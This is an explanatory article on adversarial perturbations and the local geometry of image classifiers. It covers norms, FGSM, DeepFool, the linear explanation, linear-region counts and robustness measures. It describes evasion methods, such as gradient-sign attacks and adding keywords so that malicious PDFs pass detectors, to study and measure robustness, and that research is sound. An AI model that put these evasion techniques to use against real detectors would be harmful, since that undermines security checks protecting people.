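# Adversarial Perturbations and the Local Geometry of Neural Networks

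## What does an adversarial perturbation measure?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a trained neural network change its answer. The best-known cases involve photographs. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a picture that a network labels "whale" and an altered copy that it labels "turtle", although a person sees the same whale in both. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the procedure that searches for it an attack.

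Much of the literature treats adversarial attacks as a security threat, but they are also useful for measurement. An attack looks for a nearby input on which the network gives a different answer, so the length and direction of the change to the input carry information about how the network behaves around the original. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) expect the geometric findings to matter for text or tabular data only if distances between those inputs are meaningful.

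### Regions, scores and lengths

Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. It can be written as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A classifier assigns one of ten labels to every point in that space, including the many points that look nothing like a digit, which make up most of the space. This divides the space into labelled regions.

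To choose a label, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, and the label changes there. Nobody can write down a formula for this boundary in a network of practical size, so researchers probe it from individual inputs.

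The main tool for probing a network is the input gradient. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The input gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel. If a pixel's entry is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. One can take the gradient of a class score in the same way.

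The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose one perturbation shifts all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 and another changes a single pixel from 0 to 1. The first has an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1, while both norms of the second are 1. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller in $\ell_2$ but ten times larger in $\ell_\infty$, so a distance to the boundary is meaningful only if the norm is stated.

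### The discovery

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, traces the subject back to 2004, when researchers tricked linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. Gradient-based attacks on neural networks appeared in 2013, from two groups with different aims.

The first group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, wanted to know how well malware detectors would withstand an adversary. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), they altered an image of a 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. They then added keywords to malicious PDF files, and a linear detector missed almost all of the files after five to ten additions to each.

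The second group was trying to see what networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes they found were almost invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported their sizes. One small digit classifier made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of test images. Perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, or about 1.6 in $\ell_2$ norm, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and increasing the standard deviation to 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images. The decision boundary was close to these images, but in directions that random noise almost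 never takes.

### Two search problems, two measures

Szegedy and colleagues were after the shortest change that alters the answer. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives to input $x$, and $r$ for the perturbation. Without a particular target class, the problem is

$$d_p(x) = \min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x),$$

and for images one also requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. The result $d_p(x)$ is the distance to the boundary at $x$. In the $\ell_2$ norm the solution carries a second piece of information, as Fawzi and colleagues point out: if no pixel limit gets in the way, the shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation there. An attack on this problem is a minimum-norm attack. DeepFool, which repeatedly replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, is one.

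The other problem fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and looks for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\|r\|_p \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+r, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Attacks of this kind are fixed-budget attacks. The best known is the fast gradient sign method, a single step along the signs of the input gradient, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

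The loss is only a proxy for error here, and with three or more classes, a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and its rivals 0.30 and 0.25, so its answer is right. If a perturbation raises the correct class to 0.48 and one rival to 0.50, the answer becomes wrong, but the loss falls because the correct class is now more probable. An attack that maximised the usual loss perfectly could therefore fail to find a misclassified input within the allowed perturbation size. Biggio and Roli use a different objective, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which crosses zero exactly at the decision boundary.

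Each problem gives a measure of robustness for the whole network. The first gives the average distance from an input to the boundary. The second gives robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget.

The two measures are closely related. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, take the smallest change that causes a misclassification at each input and plot the share of inputs for which it exceeds $\epsilon$. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when $\epsilon$ is zero and falls as the budget grows. Each of the $N$ test inputs adds a height of $1/N$ to the curve out to its own distance and nothing beyond it, so the area under the curve is the mean distance:

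$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is zero for an input that the network misclassifies. Fawzi and colleagues instead measure the distance to a change in the network's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a misclassified input still adds a positive distance to their average.

Robust accuracy at one budget is thus a single point on a curve, and the mean distance is the area under that curve. Either can be misleading when used alone to compare networks. Suppose two networks both classify the same four images correctly. Network A's boundary is at distance 1 from every image, while network B's is at 0.2 from two of them and 3 from the other two. B has the greater mean distance, 1.6 against 1. At a budget of 0.5, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%, but at a budget of 2, A has 0% and B still has 50%. Rankings of real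 networks also change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues tried budgets other than the reference value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

No one can solve either problem exactly for a typical large network, because the regions have complicated shapes and the space has too many dimensions to search. Attacks therefore use approximate methods, and the conclusions we can draw from an attack depend on whether it succeeds.

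If an attack finds a perturbation of length 1.6 that changes the network's answer, then 1.6 is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A shorter perturbation may still exist. Anyone can confirm the bound by running the network on the altered image, regardless of how the attack found the perturbation.

Now say an attack searches everywhere it knows how to look within length 1.6 and finds nothing. Nothing follows about the distance. Perhaps there is no such perturbation, or perhaps the search missed it. To show that the boundary is *at least* some distance away one needs a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size alters the answer at that input. Put together:

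$$\text{certified radius} \;\leq\; \text{true distance} \;\leq\; \text{shortest successful perturbation found}.$$

The same ordering holds over a test set. The share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at $\epsilon$ is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the share on which the attack failed. Running more attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each input can only lower the upper bound, and it cannot show how far that bound is from the true robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues measure the quality of an attack against the best result from a pool of attacks because the true minimum perturbation is unknown.

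Work on the lower bound dates from the discovery of adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, can amplify a change to its input. They noted that low upper bounds would rule out small adversarial perturbations, but high ones don't show that any exist. A failed attack also leaves the question open.

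Researchers have mistaken failed attacks for robustness since the field's early years. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear classifier, and they attributed this "surprising robustness" to the classifier's nonlinearity. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and they later used a gradient-based attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

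Similarly, in experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other detectors, largely because the attack's search failed. The networks' score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps on most files. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards the typical features of harmless ones, the attack got much further against the same kind of network.

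### Distance, slope, curvature and directions

The distance to the decision boundary determines whether a perturbation of a given size can change the predicted class, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is where it is. Explaining that also requires the slope, the rate at which the correct class loses its lead as the input changes. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the next-highest logit, and this lead shrinks by 4 per unit of $\ell_2$ length in the steepest direction. If that rate holds all the way, the boundary is 0.5 away. A steeper slope with a proportionally larger lead gives the same distance, so the slope alone doesn't determine the distance. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes both the slope and the lead ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary.

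The calculation goes wrong if the slope changes along the way, so its accuracy depends on curvature. "Curvature" can mean how fast the gradient of the loss changes as one moves through input space, or how fast the decision boundary turns. Fawzi and colleagues draw highly nonlinear functions with flat boundaries, so evidence about one kind of curvature is not automatically evidence about the other.

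The number of directions in which the boundary is near also matters. Theoretical results that Fawzi and colleagues review imply that, up to a constant factor, a perturbation in a random direction must be $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For a 784-pixel digit, that factor is 28, which fits the weak effect of noise in the 2013 experiments. But an attacker who can choose any direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs only about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum. With $m = 49$, a sixteenth of the dimensions, the factor falls to 4. Many different short perturbations therefore reach the boundary, although a random one of the same length rarely does.

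### Two accounts of robustness

Researchers use these tools with two different ideas of what it means for a network to be robust.

On the attack-based account, a model is robust if the strongest known attacks fail against it. This standard suits security, where the concern is what an adversary can actually do. It also applies to systems that have no equivalent of pixel distance, such as the PDF detectors, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. Anyone can refute its claims by producing a better attack. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal perturbations are useful for studying a model's sensitivity but are the wrong test of security, because a real attacker will use the whole budget to get a confident wrong answer rather than stop just across the boundary. The account's weakness is that its verdicts are provisional, since high robust accuracy can reflect either a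 strong defence or a weak attack.

On the geometric account, a model is robust if its decision boundary lies far from the data, and a further question is what shape of boundary achieves this. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call such distance "true" robustness, in contrast to a "false" sense of robustness, in which a defence blocks one particular attack or hides the model's weaknesses without removing them. Mean distance to the boundary requires no assumption about how large a perturbation the attacker can make, and it separates models that ordinary accuracy cannot. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of images with either a vertical or a horizontal stripe, where every pixel is imperceptibly brighter in the vertical-stripe images and imperceptibly darker in the horizontal-stripe ones. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by brightness alone, but a tiny shift in brightness then reverses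 its answer. A classifier that detects the stripe's direction is equally accurate, and its boundary is much further from the data.

The geometric account also depends on the choice of norm, since a model whose boundary is far away for changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. No one can compute the true distance to the boundary for most networks of practical size, so those who hold this view usually estimate it with attacks, which give only upper bounds. Both camps therefore often run the same algorithms, but they disagree about how to interpret a defence that defeats them all. On the attack-based account, the defence has passed the test for now, while on the geometric account someone still has to find out whether the boundary moved.

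## What does a single gradient step reveal?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once, at the original image, and shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing one gradient takes little more computation than classifying the image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that FGSM took 20 milliseconds per image on a small digit classifier, while the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds. FGSM is this fast because it assumes that the gradient at the image still describes the loss some distance away. How much we can learn about the network from a successful step depends on how accurate that assumption is.

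### Deriving the step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image $x$. For a small perturbation $r$, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times that pixel's gradient entry:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+r, y) \approx \mathcal{L}(x,y) + \sum_i g_i r_i .$$

FGSM treats this approximation as exact and looks for the largest possible sum when no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so one can maximise each term by itself. Where $g_i$ is positive the best change is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best change is $-\epsilon$. This gives

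$$r = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as a pixel with a large one, which costs nothing under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

An $\ell_2$ constraint limits the length of the whole perturbation $r$ to $\epsilon$, so the best step changes a pixel more when its gradient is larger in magnitude. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted rise in loss, $\sum_i g_i r_i$, is at most $\|g\|_2 \|r\|_2$, with equality only when $r$ points along $g$. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient, $r = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, with a predicted rise of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. For a two-pixel image with gradient $(3, -4)$, the $\ell_\infty$ step is $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ and raises the loss by about $7\epsilon$, while the $\ell_2$ step is $(0.6\epsilon, -0.8\epsilon)$ and raises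 it by about $5\epsilon$.

Both are cases of a general rule. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states it as a lemma: to first order, an attack of size $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm.

For logistic regression, the FGSM step is exactly the most damaging perturbation in the box. The model sorts inputs into two classes with an affine score $s = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With the label $y = +1$ or $-1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which falls as $ys$ rises, so the most damaging perturbation makes $ys$ as small as possible. Within the box, that perturbation is $-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is also the FGSM step, and it lowers $ys$ by exactly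 $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. The linear formula still misestimates how much the loss rises, because the loss is curved. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

With three or more classes the step is no longer exact, even if every logit is affine. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. The gradient of the usual loss is

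$$g = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\right),$$

an average of the directions that favour each rival over the correct class, weighted by the rivals' current probabilities. Those probabilities change along the way, and the best direction changes with them.

### Why small changes add up

An affine classifier shows why a change too faint to notice can reverse an answer. Suppose the classifier scores a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. The image's score is 1, and the label changes where the score reaches zero.

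In the $\ell_2$ norm, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the score by at most $\|w\|_2 = 0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, so the distance to the boundary is 1. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, shifting every pixel by one unit against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\|w\|_1 = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$, so the distance is 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Because all the weights are equal in size, the same perturbation is shortest in both norms.

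If coin tosses decide the sign of each pixel's change instead, each pixel still changes the score by 0.0001, but about half of them push it the wrong way. The sum of 10,000 random terms of this size is typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, a hundredth of the change produced by the chosen signs. A step in a random direction therefore needs a length on the order of 100 to reach the boundary, and half of all random directions lead away from it. Spread over 10,000 pixels, a length of 100 means changing each pixel by about 1, the whole range from black to white.

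The factor of 100 is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The same factor separates random from adversarial perturbations in the theory that Fawzi and colleagues review. Adversarially chosen contributions add up in proportion to $d$, while random ones add up in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ because most of them cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of sum to argue that high-dimensional models are fragile. If the average size of a weight is $m$ and there are $d$ inputs, an FGSM step changes the score by $\epsilon m d$, which grows in proportion to $d$ even though the change to each pixel stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this rate by accounting for how $m$ depends on $d$. Practitioners usually start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$,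 and the change in score grows like $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. The example above follows this rule, since $0.01 = 1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$. Doubling the image's width and height gives 40,000 pixels and weights of 0.005. If the score stays at 1, the $\ell_\infty$ distance halves to 0.005 and the $\ell_2$ distance remains 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows like $\sqrt{d}$ in a wide class of deep networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so they measured the gradients of those. The growth persisted after both ordinary training and training on attacked images, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more strongly. Continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling sometimes improved test accuracy, but it enlarged the gradients considerably and severely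 damaged robustness. They also found very different gradient sizes on training and test images, and suggest that away from the training data a network's gradients tend to return to what they were before training.

These results concern the slope of the loss at the image. The evidence is mixed on whether that slope stays the same over the length of a perturbation.

### The linear explanation

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave almost linearly. This contradicted a common guess, made after Szegedy and colleagues found such perturbations in 2013, that deep networks were highly nonlinear and that wrong answers filled tiny pockets between the right ones. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and a nearly linear function of many inputs is fragile for the reason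 explained above. If the proposal is right, a perturbation computed as though the network were linear should fool it.

With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier, which has affine logits, an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several affine functions, got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. A budget of 0.25 is large for a photograph, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST, arguing that the pixels are almost all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at a budget of 0.1. This budget applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the original brightness range. On one photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel,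 about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label given by a large network called GoogLeNet.

A high error rate describes the network's outputs only at the points where the steps end. Goodfellow and colleagues also examined the outputs along the way by plotting the ten logits of a maxout network against $\epsilon$ for a single image of a 4. The logits followed straight segments with a few bends, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, at least for that image.

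The linear account also predicts that different models will make similar mistakes, because models trained on the same data should learn similar weights. The researchers took images that fooled the maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points and so behave much less linearly, the agreement was 54.3%. FGSM still raised this network's error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence was 1.2% on the images it got wrong, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

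Later theory supports part of the account. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient-based procedure finds adversarial perturbations in fully connected networks with random weights. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier proofs that the output of such networks is roughly linear around an input. It also shows that a linear classifier can sort FGSM perturbations by the class of the image they came from when the network has two layers and is random or nearly random. In trained networks the sorting is imperfect, but still more accurate than the best linear classifier on the original images. FGSM directions therefore have much in common across images of a class, as one would expect if they mostly reflected a shared set of weights. However, training could destroy the near-linearity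 of a random network, so the theorems can't settle the question for networks in use.

### Counting linear regions along a line

The hidden units of many networks apply the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off for a given image. As long as no unit switches, every layer is affine, so the whole network is an affine function with a constant gradient. A set of inputs that share such a function is called a linear region. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) describes how these regions divide up the input space. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers, though networks with random weights usually have far fewer.

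We can list the regions that a single line crosses, even though listing every region near an image is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm for this called ExactLine. Given two inputs, $Q$ and $R$, it finds every point on the segment between them where the network passes from one affine piece to another.

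The method works through the network layer by layer. An affine layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment and adds no breaks. At a ReLU layer, a break occurs wherever one of the numbers entering the layer passes through zero. If that number is $Q_i$ at one end of the segment and $R_i$ at the other, it reaches zero at the fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{-Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}$$

of the way along, and the break counts if $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Sorting the breaks cuts the segment into pieces, each of which enters the next layer as a straight segment of its own, and the procedure repeats.

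Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy loan model that takes an applicant's age and income, in thousands of dollars. Its two units receive

$$-1.7 \times \text{age} + \text{income} + 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times \text{age} - 1.3 \times \text{income} + 3 .$$

As the input moves in a straight line from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50, the first quantity goes from $-1$ to 2, so its unit switches on a third of the way along. The second goes from 4 to $-2$, so its unit switches off two thirds of the way along. The line therefore has three affine pieces, which together describe the model's output at every point on it. Testing a finite number of points can miss changes in the output between them. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch of strong left turns within a range of weak left turns, which the researchers' comparison sampling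 had missed. The algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour on large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

To test the linear explanation, Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine on segments between images and FGSM-perturbed copies that the network labelled differently. The segments crossed many linear regions, whereas both ends would lie in the same region if the network were affine around the image. They then divided the number of regions per unit length along each segment by the number per unit length along a segment of equal length in a random direction. A ratio above 1 means that the FGSM direction crosses more regions.

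| Data and training | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99–1.76 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92–1.38 |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.22 | 0.97–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.78 | 1.60–2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 1.67 | 1.47–2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.84 | 1.65–2.10 |

PGD here means training on images perturbed by many small gradient steps, and DiffAI means training with computed limits on how much any perturbation within the budget could change the network's output. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM direction crosses clearly more regions than a random one for every training method. The result is weaker on MNIST, where about a quarter of the ratios for the ordinary network are below 1 and the DiffAI network shows practically no difference.

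Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their counts of linear regions falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation. They are right if the assumption is that an image and its adversarial copy share one linear region, because a single line between such a pair that crosses more than one region refutes it. But Goodfellow and colleagues' argument requires only that the slope at the image stay roughly accurate over the length of the step. Their plot of the logits had bends in it, and they described the curves as piecewise linear.

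### Many regions, and how much the slope changes

The number of regions doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. Suppose a line crosses 100 region boundaries, and at each one the slope rises or falls at random by 1% of its starting value. By the end, the slope has typically changed by about 10%, and a linear prediction of the function's total change is off by about 6%. Suppose another line crosses only one boundary, halfway along, where the slope changes sign but keeps its size. The function ends where it started, so the linear prediction fails completely.

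The higher count along FGSM directions may even be a by-product of steepness. In Patel and Montúfar's formula for the density of region boundaries near the data, a hidden unit contributes more if its input changes quickly from place to place. A direction that quickly changes the inputs to many hidden units will change the output quickly and also make more units switch. They also prove that this density, averaged over small random shifts in the units' thresholds, gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies over the data. Because this is only an upper bound, a high density doesn't imply that the output varies much.

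Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied ExactLine to integrated gradients, a method that explains a network's answer by adding up the gradient along the line from an all-black image to the image of interest. Their results show how far the number of regions can overstate the bending. For three CIFAR-10 networks, this line had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 affine pieces, but roughly 92, 92 and 223 evenly spaced gradients were enough to bring the total within 5% of its exact value. These figures leave out a few images that needed more than a thousand gradients. Either neighbouring regions have similar gradients or the differences between them largely cancel.

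Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested FGSM, which uses only one gradient. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every region on the path to the FGSM image, giving more weight to regions that contain more of the path. The average difference was more than 250%. This is much stronger evidence against the linear explanation than the region counts, because it tests the weaker assumption that the argument needs.

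A large change in the gradient along a line is not conclusive evidence that the loss is nonlinear along that line. The rise in loss depends only on the gradient's component along the line. Suppose that component stays at 1 while a perpendicular component grows from 0 to 2.5. The gradient has then changed by 250% of its starting component along the line, but the loss still climbs at exactly the predicted rate. In thousands of dimensions, the gradient can change in many such perpendicular directions. A fairer test would compare the predicted and actual scores along the line.

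Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared predictions with actual damage, and they report that the first-order term dominates in practice. Across their networks, average gradient size and vulnerability rose and fell together almost one for one. Training on attacked images also had about the same effect as directly penalising the gradient, as the linear approximation implies. But these results are averages over many images, so networks with larger gradients can be more vulnerable overall even if the gradient at any single image poorly predicts what happens along a straight line from that image.

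### How far the approximation reaches

Every smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, but an adversarial perturbation may be longer than that. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an indirect sign that the length matters. Researchers had found that adding a random step before the gradient step made FGSM more useful for training, and they credited the greater variety of the perturbations. The 2020 analysis found that variety wasn't crucial. The random step shortens the perturbation on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

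*Neural Expansion* (2026) directly measures how far the linear approximation holds in a small MNIST network. For 50 digits, the researchers sorted the input directions by how strongly the network's last hidden layer responds to them. They then moved along 100 of these directions until the cosine similarity between the true output and its linear approximation fell to 0.95. The approximation lasted to a distance of about 1.2 in the directions of weakest response, but only about 0.4 in those of strongest response. It thus fails soonest in the network's most sensitive directions, which fits the higher region counts along FGSM directions on CIFAR-10.

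In the early experiments, an FGSM step of 0.25 on every pixel of a digit had an $\ell_2$ length of $0.25 \times 28 = 7$. If both measurements use the same pixel scale, this is more than 17 times the distance over which the approximation held in the most sensitive directions. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found were much shorter, averaging about 1.6, but that is still four times this distance. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the 2026 test ignores errors in the size of the output. Still, it makes it unlikely that the network was close to linear along the steps that produced the 89.4% error rate.

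The approximation can also fail completely. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested it on ImageNet by taking the affine function that a network computes at an image and solving for the perturbation that would make a chosen wrong class win if this function held everywhere. All 54 perturbations found this way left the linear region they came from, and none changed the network's prediction. They were far larger than any standard attack budget, so the result is little evidence about FGSM at small $\epsilon$. Their size may be partly due to the search minimising the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favours large changes to a few pixels. In the affine example with 10,000 inputs, an $\ell_1$ search without limits on pixel values could put the entire change on one pixel, which would have to move by 100.

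*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), a study of vision, uses a more suitable measure. For each image, the researchers increase the FGSM budget until the network makes a mistake, and call that budget $\epsilon^*$. They then average the squared gap between the true class's score and a linear approximation of it over all budgets from zero to $2\epsilon^*$. Unlike a count of regions or a fixed distance, this measure depends on how far the attack must move each image to succeed. Comparing networks this way would require a common scale for their scores, because multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the squared gap by a hundred.

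### What a successful step establishes

If FGSM changes a network's answer at a budget of $\epsilon$, the gradient at that one image contained enough information to pick, from an enormous number of sign patterns, one that leads to a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size usually does not.

A successful single-step attack doesn't show that the network is linear along the step, and it is weaker evidence of linearity when the budget is larger. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and the gradient predicts that a step of 0.01 per pixel will erase the lead. If the slope drops to a tenth of its starting value after 0.005, half the lead is still left at that point, and the boundary is at 0.055, more than five times as far away as predicted. An attack with a budget of 0.25 still succeeds.

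For the same reason, an error rate under FGSM is a poor measure of how linear a network is. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses it as one. The paper is about altering training images so that networks can't learn much from them, and it takes a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of more linear behaviour. But two perfectly linear classifiers can differ completely on this test. Give both a lead of 1 at the same image, and let the lead shrink by 100 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ change in one and by 10 in the other. At a budget of 0.05, FGSM fools the first and fails on the second. The region counts of Sotoudeh and Thakur point the other way too. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network crossed about 1.5 times as many regions along the same lines as a PGD-trained one and about 3.4 times as many as a DiffAI-trained one, so the networks trained to resist attacks were the more linear ones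 by that measure. (On MNIST, the PGD-trained network crossed slightly more regions than the ordinary one.)

By contrast, a failure at a very large budget can be evidence that the network isn't linear. If all the logits were affine, a long enough FGSM step would always change a correct answer. The loss gradient is a weighted average of the directions that favour each rival class over the correct one. A step that increases this average must favour at least one rival, which would overtake the correct class if the step were long enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM couldn't fool the network on every image, even with a very large $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that almost any sufficiently large $\epsilon$ works if the direction is right, but the plot they gave as evidence followed a single image. The attack could also fail because the gradient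 is rounded to zero or because pixel values are limited. Otherwise, the slope must have changed enough along the line to stop the rival from overtaking the correct class.

If a step succeeds, the distance to the boundary is at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_2$, but both bounds can be very loose. The sign step is particularly inefficient in $\ell_2$ because it changes every pixel by the same amount, even those that hardly affect the score. On an affine score whose weights follow a bell curve, the step must be about 1.25 times as long as the shortest perturbation to reach the boundary. If nearly all of the weight is on 1% of the pixels, it must be about ten times as long.

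Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with their own attack, DeepFool, by the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations relative to the image. FGSM's perturbations were five times as long as DeepFool's on a small convolutional MNIST network and about 25 times as long on GoogLeNet. Some of that gap comes from how they ran FGSM. They used one $\epsilon$ for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so an image right beside the boundary received the same large step as one much further away. Raising $\epsilon$ separately for each image until its label changes would remove this excess, but the search would still follow a single direction, computed at the original image.

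## How does DeepFool estimate the distance to the boundary?

At each point, DeepFool treats the network as affine, computes the shortest perturbation that would reach the affine network's boundary, and moves there. It then computes a new direction from the new point. It needs no budget because the scores determine how far each step goes. The sum of the steps is its estimate of the shortest perturbation, and the length of that sum is its estimate of the distance to the boundary.

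### The two-class case

Suppose there are two classes and an affine score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, positive for one class and negative for the other. The boundary, where $s(x) = 0$, is a hyperplane, the counterpart in many dimensions of a straight line in the plane. A perturbation $r$ reaches it if $w \cdot r = -s(x)$. As with the $\ell_2$ gradient step, the most efficient direction is parallel to $w$, so the shortest such perturbation is

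$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

The perpendicular from the image to the hyperplane has length $|s(x)| / \|w\|_2$. For an affine classifier, this length is the exact distance to the boundary.

A network's score isn't affine, so DeepFool puts the gradient at the current point in place of $w$ and repeats the calculation:

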